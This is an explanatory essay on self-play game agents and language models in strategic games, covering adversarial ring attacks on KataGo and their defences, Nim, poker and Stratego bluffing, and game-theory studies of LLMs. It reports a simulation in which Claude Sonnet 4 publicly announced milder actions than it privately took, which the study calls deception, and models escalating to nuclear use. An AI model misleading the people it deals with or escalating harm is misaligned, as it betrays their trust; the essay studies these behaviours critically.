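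The adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats, so the three form a cycle. Wang and colleagues see this as a challenge to the view, from the spinning-top study, that strong play is mostly transitive. But two of the three players are weak, so the result doesn't show that such cycles exist among the strongest programs.

The weakness isn't limited to KataGo. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the adversary loses to amateurs and would normally be expected to win none. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, then learned the method from the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which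 a professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used the attack against several more programs, so it must be a general strategy rather than one lucky sequence of moves.

Go players had used KataGo since 2019 and, as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. Matches against people are therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe. Ataraxos, a self-play agent for Stratego, won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1 against the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer. He knew that its strategy was fixed and could probe it for weaknesses throughout the series. The series was a better test than a single game, but the KataGo adversary needed over 2,000 GPU-days to find and perfect its attack.

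### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from positions in which the attack was already under way. He later added more positions as players found other versions of the attack. The new networks soon learned to beat the original adversary, but Wang and colleagues trained that adversary further and it started winning again.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. In iterated adversarial training, KataGo learned to beat the current adversary, the adversary then looked for a new attack, and the cycle repeated nine times. KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen adversary and the rest against itself.

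For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. A convolutional network processes the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas, so it might learn to judge whether a group is safe using a local test that fails on a long ring. The researchers trained the transformer from scratch by self-play, and it won two of three games against professionals.

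The table shows how often the attackers won. The May 2023 results are from Wang and colleagues. The others are from Tseng and colleagues, except for the 27%, which comes from *Beyond the Board*, the research organization FAR.AI's account of the same work.

| Defended program | Original ring attack | Ring attack trained further against the defence |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 6% without search | 47% at 4,096 simulations |
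| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | 65% at 4,096 simulations, 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds of iterated training | A few percent at most | 42% at 65,536 simulations |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 simulations | 78% at 65,536 simulations |

Each defence worked against the attack it was trained against, or at least made attacks require more computation, but none withstood a new attack. Wu added positions from the attacks on the December 2023 network to KataGo's training, but another ring attack still won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 simulations. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 network. Their "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 simulations. In it, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and the rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing.

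Iterated training did limit the attacks that used less computation. One adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defended network's computation, won 81% of games when that network used 512 simulations but 4% when it used 4,096. Another adversary's win rate fell from 91.5% to 5%, according to FAR.AI's page *Iterated adversarial training*. Someone with enough computation for more search can therefore greatly reduce losses to these particular adversaries.

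Newer work has again changed the network's design. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025) alternates convolutional layers with transformer layers, which reduced an adversary's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. Earlier defences also did well until someone trained a new adversary against them, so testing this network against a newly trained adversary would be more informative.

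### A children's game that self-play fails to learn

Reports in early 2026 described an AlphaZero-style program failing at Nim, a game with a complete mathematical solution. Queen Mary University of London announced the research in March in *Søren Riis and Bei Zhou show AI's game-playing still has flaws* (2026). The research paper is *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022), which the journal *Machine Learning* has since published.

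In Nim, two players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player can find the right move by writing each heap as a sum of different powers of two. Heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9 become 1, 2+1, 4+1, 4+1 and 8+1. The player to move is losing if every power of two appears an even number of times. Here 8 and 2 each appear once, 4 appears twice and 1 appears five times, so the player to move can win. The only winning move is to take 7 from the heap of 9, which leaves 2 and makes every count even.

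A count's parity is whether it is odd or even. Parity is difficult for neural networks to learn because partial information is useless. Someone who sees most of a chess board can usually guess reasonably well who is ahead, but in Nim, one hidden heap can make it impossible to do better than chance. A network that has learned part of the pattern may therefore predict no better than one that has learned nothing, so training gets little signal for improvement.

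Zhou and Riis trained programs to play Nim with five, six and seven heaps, starting with 1, 3, 5 counters and so on. After 500 rounds of training, the five-heap network correctly identified which player was winning in about 90% of positions, compared with a little over 60% for the six-heap network and about 50% for the seven-heap network, which was no better than guessing. Search couldn't make up for this, as more than 4 million simulations from the seven-heap starting position failed to identify any of the three winning moves.

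The network for the smaller game also misjudged some positions. In the example above, the five-heap network gave a probability of 97.4% to taking 8 counters from the last heap, which is a losing move. The search then used only about 9 of its 4.2 million simulations on the winning move.

Zhou and Riis distinguish between a champion, who can win from the normal starting position, and an expert, who finds the right move in any legal position. A champion may succeed by steering games towards familiar positions. Ratings based on games between versions of the same program measure only a champion's skill, and the five-heap program's rating rose quickly despite its blind spots. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero, also has blind spots. In a game against Stockfish, it missed a forced checkmate in five moves, and it failed to find the checkmate even after examining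 more than a million positions.

### What the network can't learn and what self-play doesn't visit

Two further experiments by Zhou and Riis help separate these causes. In the first, they replaced the five-heap network with tables that stored a separate policy and value for every position. A table can represent any strategy exactly, but it learns nothing about positions that self-play doesn't visit. The tables reached about 80% accuracy and chose the right move about twice as often as the network. The rest of the training was identical, so the network must have caused much of the difficulty in choosing moves. The tables' remaining errors must have come from positions that self-play visited too rarely or labelled wrongly.

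The second experiment gave each player separate heaps. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time to avoid running out of moves, and the same kind of network learned it within ten rounds. This confirms that the training program worked, but the strategy is so simple that the experiment can't show that parity in particular caused the trouble in ordinary Nim.

There is another reason to think parity may not be the full explanation. Judging who is winning depends on parity as much as choosing a move does, but the tables judged this only about as well as the network did. Both experiments also used only five heaps, while the worst failures occurred with seven. Zhou and Riis acknowledge that they didn't try every kind of network, and that a network ignoring the order of the heaps might do better.

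A network that has trouble learning a strategy from self-play may still learn it if given better information. Queen Mary University of London's *NIM*, an online demonstration of Riis's later work, compares a network that is given only the current position with one that is also given the previous position. The first stays near chance, while the second can learn to undo the effect of the opponent's last move.

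Kong, Ram and Yu found in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* that earlier positions weren't enough in Chomp, a related game about eating squares from a chocolate bar. When they added training examples labelled with the correct moves, the resulting program played full games perfectly on a 10-by-11 board and almost perfectly on a 9-by-10 board. The same method improved play in Connect Four but didn't make it perfect. So at least on the larger Chomp board, the network could represent the moves it needed, but self-play had failed to teach them.

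### Which explanation fits the Go results

KataGo's weakness comes partly from too little exploration and partly from poor generalization from the examples it gets. Rings of stones are rare in ordinary self-play, and adding a small number of them to training taught KataGo to beat the original attack. But nine rounds of practice against ring attacks still didn't teach it a defense that worked against slightly different rings. People see the differences as minor, and beginners can learn to defend against all of these rings from a short explanation.

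The vision transformer's losses show that convolution isn't the only cause of the weakness, although Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would fix it. They consider self-play a likely remaining cause, because an opponent with the same strength and the same way of judging positions gives the agent little reason to explore. They reach this view by eliminating other causes, but the vulnerable programs also all use deep neural networks, which could also be a cause.

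KataGo's weaknesses show that it hasn't converged to an equilibrium, where its exploitability would be zero. Methods designed to approach an equilibrium, such as leagues or PSRO, might find and remove such weaknesses. Both teams suggest trying them, but neither tested them on Go. Iterated training resembles a small league with one exploiter. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them, which suggests that a full league would require a lot of computation.

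Networks trained on human games probably share these faults, though neither team attacked a network trained only on such games. Large rings of stones are uncommon in human play too, so the training data would contain few examples of how to defend them. A person who meets one can count the empty points around it, but a network trained to imitate people learns only which moves they played, and may not learn to count. It would be more likely to learn if the data included many games in which people had faced the attack.

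For Nim, how well a network learns from recorded games depends largely on who played them. According to Zhou and Riis, even a modest share of wrong labels can reduce a network to guessing at parity when the input is moderately long. Games between ordinary players would contain many wrong moves, as early self-play does. A record of perfect play would avoid wrong labels, but the network would still have to learn parity from it.

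## Why self-play agents learn to bluff

Unlike Go and Nim, poker has hidden information. Players see only their own cards, so someone with a weak hand can win by bluffing, or betting as if the hand were strong. Developers don't have to program a self-play agent to bluff. In many games with hidden information, players who sometimes bluff do better than those who never do, so an agent trained only on its results can learn to bluff.

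A small card game shows why self-play agents learn to bluff. Two players each put 1 into the pot. The first player draws a card that is equally likely to win or lose, and only the first player sees it. The first player can then check or bet another 1. If the first player checks, there is a showdown, where the card decides who takes the pot. After a bet, the second player can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching the bet, which also leads to a showdown.

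With a winning card, the first player wins 1 by checking. Betting wins 1 if the second player folds and 2 if the second player calls, so the first player should always bet. With a losing card, the first player loses 1 by checking. Betting a losing card is a bluff, which wins 1 if the second player folds and loses 2 if the second player calls.

Suppose the first player bluffs with a share b of losing cards, and the second player calls a share c of bets. The first player's average earnings per hand are

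u = ½(1 + c) + ½[b(1 − 3c) − (1 − b)] = ½(c + 2b − 3bc)

Bluffing more often raises the first player's average earnings if the second player calls less than 2/3 of bets, and lowers them if the second player calls more than 2/3. Calling more often lowers those earnings only if the first player bluffs with more than 1/3 of losing cards. At equilibrium, the first player therefore bluffs with 1/3 of losing cards, the second player calls 2/3 of bets, and the first player earns an average of 1/3 per hand.

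One bet in four is then a bluff. Calling costs 1 and can win 3, so the second player breaks even by calling and has no reason to call more or less often.

At this equilibrium, bluffing raises the first player's average winnings with a winning card from 1 to 5/3. The second player has to call most bets to stop bluffing from doing better than checking, but could safely fold to every bet from a player who never bluffs. With a losing card, the first player loses 1 on average whether they bluff or check.

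The right frequencies also depend on the size of the bet. If the bet is 2 instead of 1, at equilibrium the bettor bluffs with half of the losing cards and the opponent calls half of the bets.

### Copied bluffs and learned bluffs

The table shows what the first player earns per hand with different bluffing habits.

| Losing cards bluffed | If the opponent always folds | If the opponent always calls | Against a best response |
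|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| All | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A clone of players who bluff with 10% of their losing cards will also bluff at that rate, and an opponent who notices can limit its winnings to 0.1 per hand by always folding. A clone of players who bluff 60% of the time earns only 0.2 per hand against an opponent who always calls. Recording more hands from the same players would only make the clone copy their error more precisely.

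The copied bluffing rate may still work well against the recorded players. If they call 90% of bets, the 10% bluffer earns about 0.42 per hand against them, more than the equilibrium player's 1/3. An offline reinforcement learning agent would learn from the data that bluffs lost money against these opponents and stop bluffing altogether. An opponent who folds to every bet would then hold its winnings to 0.

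In self-play, a copy of the agent plays the second seat and learns to exploit the agent's errors. Suppose the agent starts by bluffing with 10% of its losing cards. Only one bet in 11 is then a bluff, too few to justify a call, so the copy learns to fold. Once the copy calls fewer than 2/3 of bets, bluffing earns more than checking, and the agent starts to bluff more. If the agent bluffs with 60% of its losing cards, three bets in eight are bluffs, so the copy learns to call and the bluffs begin to lose money. Training therefore pushes the bluffing frequency back towards 1/3 from either side, but without averaging or regularization, the bluffing and calling frequencies may circle the equilibrium instead of settling there.

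### From poker to Stratego

Real poker has many more hands and several rounds of betting, but the incentive to bluff is the same. Libratus beat four leading players in 2017, and Pluribus later extended this success to six-player Texas hold'em, as Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* recounts. Both programs learned a basic strategy through self-play, using versions of counterfactual regret minimization, and refined it by search during matches.

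Searching is harder in poker than in chess. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that the value of a decision also depends on what the player would have done with other hidden information. In the small card game, betting a winning card earns 1 + c, and an opponent who knows the player's strategy will choose c according to how often the player bets losing cards. A program therefore can't work out the best action for its hand without considering the other hands it might have held.

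Poker programs can do this because a player in Texas hold'em has only 1,326 possible hands. Stratego, a board game like chess with hidden pieces, has more than 10³³ possible arrangements, far too many for the methods that worked in poker.

Each Stratego player secretly arranges 40 pieces on the board, including a Flag, six Bombs and a range of soldiers. The opponent sees where the pieces are but not what they are. When one piece moves onto another, both players learn what the two pieces are, and the weaker one leaves the board. The Marshal, ranked 10, is the strongest piece. The Spy can capture the Marshal by attacking it but loses to almost every other piece. A player usually wins by capturing the opponent's Flag.

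### DeepNash's bluffs

DeepNash, a program from DeepMind, learned to arrange and move its Stratego pieces entirely by self-play, using R-NaD to keep training from cycling between strategies. It doesn't search ahead or keep an explicit estimate of the opponent's hidden pieces. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes three bluffs from DeepNash's games against people.

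In the first, DeepNash used an unidentified Scout, a weak piece ranked 2, to chase the opponent's known Colonel, ranked 8. *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) notes that DeepNash had already lost its only General, ranked 9, so if the pursuer was stronger than a Colonel, it had to be the Marshal. The opponent apparently took the Scout for the Marshal and brought up the Spy to ambush it. The Scout captured the Spy, so by risking a minor piece, DeepNash removed the main threat to its real Marshal.

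In the second bluff, DeepNash did the reverse, moving its unidentified Marshal in a way that the opponent seems to have read as a bluff by a weaker piece. The opponent attacked with a known Colonel and lost it.

In the third example, DeepNash moved a Scout close to the opponent's Marshal, where it could easily pass for a Spy. This allowed DeepNash's 7 to capture an opposing 5 a few moves later. The capture also stopped the 5 from taking the Scout and revealing that it wasn't a Spy.

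The first two examples work much like the card game. A Scout that chases a Colonel can pass for a Marshal only if Marshals also chase Colonels, just as a losing card can pass for a winning one only because the player also bets winning cards. DeepNash gained the other benefit of bluffing when the opponent attacked its disguised Marshal, as a player does when an opponent who suspects a bluff calls a bet on a winning card.

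These examples show that self-play can produce recognizable bluffs without human games to copy. They are weaker evidence of how well DeepNash bluffs, because Perolat and colleagues picked them to illustrate its abilities and don't report how often such moves failed. Perolat and colleagues also infer what the opponents believed from the opponents' moves.

DeepNash also learned to give up material advantage to keep its pieces' identities hidden. In one position, it could have captured a piece ranked 6 with its General, but it gave this move zero probability, probably because the capture would have revealed the General. In another, it had lost a 7 and an 8 but had identified many of the opponent's strongest pieces and revealed none of its own remaining pieces. It estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and it won.

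DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against people on Gravon, an online games site, and placed third in its rankings. Sokota and colleagues, who developed a rival program, note that most strong players had left Gravon by then. The opponents also didn't know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no particular reason to look for a weakness they could exploit again. In demonstration games against attendees at the 2023 Stratego World Championship, DeepNash won 19 and lost 9. These results show that DeepNash was a strong player, but not that it had approached an equilibrium.

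### Ataraxos and what search adds

Sokota and colleagues' own program, Ataraxos, did much better against top players. Besides its win over Pim Niemeijer, it won 38 games and lost 2 in a demonstration at the 2025 World Championship. The two demonstrations had different human players, so their results aren't exactly comparable. Sokota and colleagues proposed a direct match, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer works.

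Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices. It took a week on 16 GPUs, plus four days on four GPUs for the network that estimates hidden pieces. Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash cost $3 million to $4.5 million, based partly on one developer's memory of how long it took. Ataraxos cost less partly because hardware time was cheaper and partly because it needed fewer games, about 160 million compared with 5.5 billion for DeepNash.

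Ataraxos trains with a regularized form of policy-gradient self-play, similar to the methods that did best in Rudolph and colleagues' comparison. Early in training, it makes large updates while a penalty keeps its play close to random. The updates and the penalty then shrink. When the developers reduced the penalty too quickly, the agent improved fast at first but lost its randomness, stopped learning and often became easy to exploit. The card game suggests this happens because an agent that has completely stopped bluffing can't detect that its opponents have started to fold.

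Before each move, Ataraxos also searches. One network, trained on self-play games, proposes possible identities for the opponent's hidden pieces. For each legal move, the program then plays the game forward from these possible positions, using its ordinary move network for both sides. It runs about 1,000 continuations of 40 moves each and averages the estimated results. Finally, it chooses a move at random with probabilities

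π(a) ∝ [e^q(a) · ρ(a)^α · p(a)^β]^(1/(α + β))

Here p(a) is the move network's original probability for move a, and q(a) is the search's estimate of the result, between −1 and 1. The fixed policy ρ is close to uniform, and α and β are 0.002 and 0.02. If the network gives a bluff a probability of 20% and a safe move 80%, ρ gives both the same probability, and the search estimates a result 0.02 higher for the bluff, then the probability of the bluff rises to about 41%. If β were zero, the program would bluff nearly every time.

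The pull towards the original probabilities is essential. Without search, the move network had an Elo rating of 2095, and the search used against Niemeijer raised this to about 2218. With β set to zero, the rating fell to 1733, far below that of the network without search. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search then relies too heavily on peculiarities of its own move network that other opponents don't share. Choosing the apparently best move almost every time probably also makes the agent more predictable, which is a disadvantage in a game of bluffing.

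A gain of 123 Elo points normally means winning about two-thirds of games, but Sokota and colleagues caution that Elo is a flawed measure in Stratego because strong players randomize heavily. They also tested search in Barrage, a version with eight pieces per player where bluffing matters more. Without search, Ataraxos beat Niemeijer by 26 wins to 21 with 3 draws. With search, it beat him by 31 to 14 with 5 draws, even though by then he had more experience of its style. Over 50 games, that improvement could easily be luck, so the Elo measurements are better evidence that search helps.

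Sokota and colleagues report what players noticed about Ataraxos's style, though they don't describe particular bluffs. It uses some bluffs less often than people do, but it also uses others that people consider much too risky. Its movements make its pieces hard to identify. It surrounds its Flag with Bombs in only about two-thirds of games, so an opponent can't assume that the Flag is behind them. Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026) quotes Gabriele Farina, one of the developers, as saying that people may panic when their most valuable piece is exposed, whereas Ataraxos doesn't overreact and so doesn't reveal hidden information.

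An agent trained to imitate human games would probably have copied the human bluffs and signs of panic. The differences in style and Ataraxos's results suggest that even top players bluff at the wrong times or with the wrong frequency. But the observations are impressions rather than counts, and nobody has trained an imitation agent with the same network to compare how often it and Ataraxos bluff.

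### Whether a bluffing agent deceives

Perolat and colleagues use the words "deception" and "bluffing", but say these words describe how a human observer would naturally interpret DeepNash's moves. Whether DeepNash actually deceived anyone depends on what deception requires.

Under a functional definition, an agent deceives when its action benefits it by causing a false belief, whether or not it intends to deceive. A harmless hoverfly that looks like a wasp deceives birds, because its stripes spread by making birds avoid it. DeepNash's use of a Scout to chase the Colonel also seems to meet this definition. The opponent treated the Scout as the Marshal, DeepNash captured a Spy, and training had presumably made moves like this more likely because they had helped to win games.

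The card game shows that even this definition needs care. Before a bet, the second player should estimate a 50% chance that the first player holds a winning card. After a bet at equilibrium, the right estimate is 75%, because three in four bets are made with winning cards. That estimate is correct on average, but if the bet is a bluff, the second player has become more confident of something false. An equilibrium bluff can therefore mislead an opponent about the card even if the opponent knows the first player's strategy.

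A clone that bluffs too rarely or too often can mislead people about both, at least until they notice how often it bluffs. Unlike a self-play agent, the clone bluffs because the recorded players did, whether or not their bluffs worked. If deception requires that an action persist because it misleads others, a self-play agent's bluffs meet this condition more clearly than the clone's, even though the people the clone copies probably meant to deceive.

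Other definitions require the agent to act with the intent of making someone believe something false. John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, had something like this in mind when he described bluffing as "asking yourself what is the other man going to think I mean to do".

Good bluffing alone doesn't show that an agent has this kind of intent. A program could play the first seat of the card game perfectly using one stored number, the probability 1/3, which contains no information about the second player's beliefs. DeepNash's reward depends only on the result of the game, and its developers gave it no component for modelling what its opponent thinks.

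However, an agent that only maximizes wins could still intend to deceive. Human poker players usually want to win too, and they intend to mislead their opponents in order to do so. A large network might learn to represent what its opponent believes because that information helps it win.

Ataraxos comes somewhat closer to intent than the single stored number does. Its inputs include a rough estimate of what each of its own pieces could be from the opponent's point of view, and which enemy pieces each has threatened. Its search can also favour a bluff because the simulated opponent, who can't see what the bluffing piece is, responds badly to it. But this opponent is a copy of Ataraxos, and the search only averages the results without checking whether the opponent has formed a false belief.

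Better evidence would come from looking inside the network for a representation of what the opponent thinks a piece is, and testing whether changing this representation changes the agent's moves. Neither Perolat and colleagues nor Sokota and colleagues report such a test.

The functional definition is more useful for predicting what a win-maximizing agent will do, because it depends on things researchers can observe or change. If the second player in the card game always calls, bluffing loses money and training will remove it. If opponents sometimes fold too often, bluffing will come back, whether or not the agent intends to deceive.

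## How models trained on text behave in strategic games

A language model first learns about strategy from human writing, including chess manuals, poker forums, game-theory textbooks and histories of wars. It can learn how experts describe good play, what people consider fair and where they tend to go wrong. But training a model to predict text doesn't penalize it for being exploited. If the rock-paper-scissors players in the text throw rock half the time, the model learns to predict rock that often, as any model trained by imitation would, even if the text also explains why playing all three moves equally often is safer. The model may also learn that explanation, and the prompt can affect whether it follows the explanation or imitates the players in a game.

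Current models learn from post-training as well as from this fixed dataset. Developers usually fine-tune a model on example answers and then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. They also train many newer models with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. If a model cooperates in a game, it may be imitating people who cooperated, or RLHF may have trained it to give the cooperative-sounding answers that raters prefer.

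### Models before and after post-training

One way to separate these influences is to compare a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with its post-trained version. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 such pairs. The models predicted people's choices instead of playing. For each of 10,050 decisions that people had made in games of several rounds, the study compared the probability that each model gave to each choice with what the person chose.

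In one game, a seller learns whether a product is good and sends the buyer a message about it. The seller profits from every sale, so in a single round the buyer has no reason to believe the message, but over 20 rounds the buyer can find out how honest the seller is. The other games involve bargaining over a sum of money, negotiating a price, and repeatedly choosing whether to cooperate or coordinate.

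The base model predicted people's choices better than the post-trained model in 213 of 235 usable comparisons. It usually still did better when both models received the prompt in the same format, so the format doesn't explain the result. But in one-round games, the post-trained model did better about four times as often as the base model, and its predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium. Post-trained models also did better in the first round of longer games, before the players had any history to react to.

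Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training moves a model's predictions towards how people should play and away from how they actually play, which includes retaliating and holding grudges. This is good evidence that post-training changes what a model has learned from text about conflict, but much weaker evidence about how the model would play, because a model can predict retaliation without retaliating. The people in these records were also playing against language models, often without knowing it, and might have behaved differently against other people.

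### Predicting an opponent without adapting to it

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had five models play 1,224 games of ten rounds each, with two options per player. They then looked more closely at two games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In their version, each player gets 8 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. Defecting therefore earns more in any single round, whatever the other player does, but two defectors earn less than two cooperators.

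GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, cooperated in every round with a partner that always cooperated. It earned 80 points but could have earned 100 by defecting every time. When another partner defected in the first round and cooperated from then on, GPT-4 defected in every remaining round. GPT-4 earned 90 points and the partner earned 10. If GPT-4 had kept cooperating, it would have earned 72 and the partner 82.

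GPT-4 was therefore not simply maximizing its own score, or it would have exploited the first partner as well. It became more forgiving when the researchers told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes.

In the second game, called the battle of the sexes, the players earn points only if they choose the same option. The player whose favourite it is gets 10 and the other gets 7. People often solve this by taking turns. When GPT-4 played a partner that alternated between the options, it chose its own favourite every time, so they matched in only half the rounds. GPT-4 earned 50 points, instead of the 85 it would have earned by taking turns.

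When asked, GPT-4 correctly predicted this partner's alternation from round 5 onwards, and from round 3 when it was only observing the game, but it didn't use these predictions when choosing its own moves. When prompted to predict the partner's next choice before making its own, it began to take turns. In an experiment with 195 people, this prompt also improved coordination between GPT-4 and its human partners.

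One might expect a gap between predicting and acting after training that rewards only correct descriptions of a pattern. A reinforcement learning agent practising this game would have lost points each time it ignored the pattern. But GPT-4 had also gone through post-training, and Akata and colleagues didn't test the version from before post-training, so the cause of the gap remains uncertain.

GPT-4 is also an old model. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2024) compared three standard models with three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models did better in three classic games and often matched or beat people. Their post-training may have taught them a general skill that carries over to games. But some of the reasoning models were also newer than the standard ones, so the comparison doesn't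 isolate the effect of reasoning.

Doing well in such games is weak evidence of a model's strength at chess or poker. The rules of such games fit into a few lines of the prompt, and textbooks discuss the best strategies, whereas a chess player has to calculate in positions that nobody has written about. Ruoss and colleagues' chess network managed without calculating ahead, but it learned from an engine's evaluations, and ordinary writing about chess is a much poorer source of them. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that studies of strategic behaviour have typically given models only a script as a prompt, without tools or additional reasoning methods. A model could play chess far better if it could run a chess engine.

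### Cooperation that changes from version to version

Recent models behave much alike in competitive games but differ widely in how often they cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in single-round prisoner's dilemmas.

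Affonso calls these tendencies "strategic personalities" because models from the same developer often behave alike. But a new version can behave very differently. Google's Gemini Flash models cooperated 8.3% of the time in version 2.0 and 56.8% in version 3. Cooperation fell across OpenAI's Mini models, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Affonso also reports a 33-fold fall in cooperation at OpenAI, but this compares GPT-4o Mini with the smaller GPT-5 Nano, so part of the fall may be due to size.

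The clearest differences appeared at the end of the game. The prompt specified ten rounds, so each model could work out that nobody could punish a defection in the last one.

| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 10 | After the other player cooperated | After the other player defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% | 56.9% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 0% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
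| GPT-5 Nano | Under 2.7% | Under 2.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

GPT-5 Nano's play is close to the equilibrium, which is to defect in every round. Both players should defect in round 10, so cooperating in round 9 can't secure future cooperation, and the same argument applies back to round 1. But constant defection does poorly against many opponents. One example is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move. In Affonso's main version of the game, mutual cooperation earns 3 points each and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. Against tit-for-tat, defecting throughout earns 14 points, cooperating throughout earns 30, and cooperating until a final defection earns 32. The last of these is Gemini 3 Pro's pattern, and it is the best response to tit-for-tat.

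Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in more than half of the final rounds, compared with 10–20% for people. Affonso suggests that the model's training may have made cooperation valuable in itself. The model's average in those rounds probably understates how often it cooperated with partners who were still cooperating, because its opponents were fixed strategies, some of which always defect, and it rarely cooperated after a defection.

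The overall rates are also hard to compare because the models faced different opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro played only against fixed strategies, with a single trial for each combination of game and opponent. GPT-5 Nano also played against other language models, some of which defected often. The first round gives a fairer comparison because no player has yet responded to another's moves, and the difference there is even larger. The exact percentages may be unreliable, since the reported trials for the two groups of models add up to about 57,900, more than the stated total of 51,906.

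Affonso attributes the models' shared competence to similar training text and their differences in cooperation to post-training. That would fit Shapira and colleagues' results. But Affonso didn't test base models and acknowledges that the data can't identify the cause.

Older models differed between versions. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2025), in *Nicer than Humans*, found that Llama 2 was more cooperative than people in the prisoner's dilemma, while Llama 3 exploited its opponents unless they always cooperated. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that changing the language of the prompt sometimes affected behaviour as much as switching to another model, and that models defected more near the end of games.

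*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. The same instruction to be "rational" pushed different models in opposite directions. This may be because a model could take "rational" to mean either defecting, as the equilibrium requires, or cooperating for the sake of later rounds.

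Za and colleagues also tested whether models cooperate more with copies of themselves. Cooperation depended on whether the other player was likely to make the same choice. Models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices matched their own as with a copy. If the other player is certain to choose the same option, cooperating earns 3 points in Affonso's game and defecting earns 1. Self-play training doesn't use this reasoning, because each update treats the opponent's policy as fixed.

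Despite these differences, a model's behaviour is partly predictable. Using 5 to 10 test scenarios, Za and colleagues could explain about half of the variation in a model's choices in new scenarios, and up to 70% in the best case. This can help in choosing which model to deploy, but much of the variation remains unexplained. Because behaviour can change greatly between versions, it seems sensible to repeat the test after every upgrade.

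### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, put models in a much more elaborate conflict. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, including one game by each model against itself. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next action. Each then announced an action publicly and chose its real action privately, from 30 options ranging from total surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced the chosen action with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident.

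At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently depending on whether the game had a deadline. It mostly showed restraint in its four open-ended games against the other models, and lost all of them. It won six of its eight games with a deadline. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser option that the accident rule then raised to the maximum.

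Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time while the conflict was at a low level. Once it chose more serious actions, they were usually more aggressive than it had announced. Payne regards this as deliberate deception, in which Claude built trust and then took advantage of it. The pattern could mislead an opponent, but unlike a self-play agent, Claude hadn't learned to mislead by winning this game, because Payne tested the models without training them on it.

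The set-up also encouraged some of this behaviour. Each model had to make a public announcement and take a private action, which gave it an obvious opportunity to deceive. The models also had to assess their opponents' credibility, so their writing about it isn't surprising in itself. Payne quotes Gemini describing unpredictability as a strategic tool, but notes that the briefing had described one of the two leaders as unpredictable. Some scenarios included a statement that the opportunity might never come again, which is a strong hint to act.

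The scoring is a more serious problem for the game's realism. Every game had a winner, decided by a knockout or the final balance between the two sides, while a real nuclear war could leave both countries far worse off than losing territory would. GPT-5.2's restraint counts as failure under the game's rules, but it might be the better policy in a real crisis. The models also risked nothing, and may have treated the crisis as fiction or a board game.

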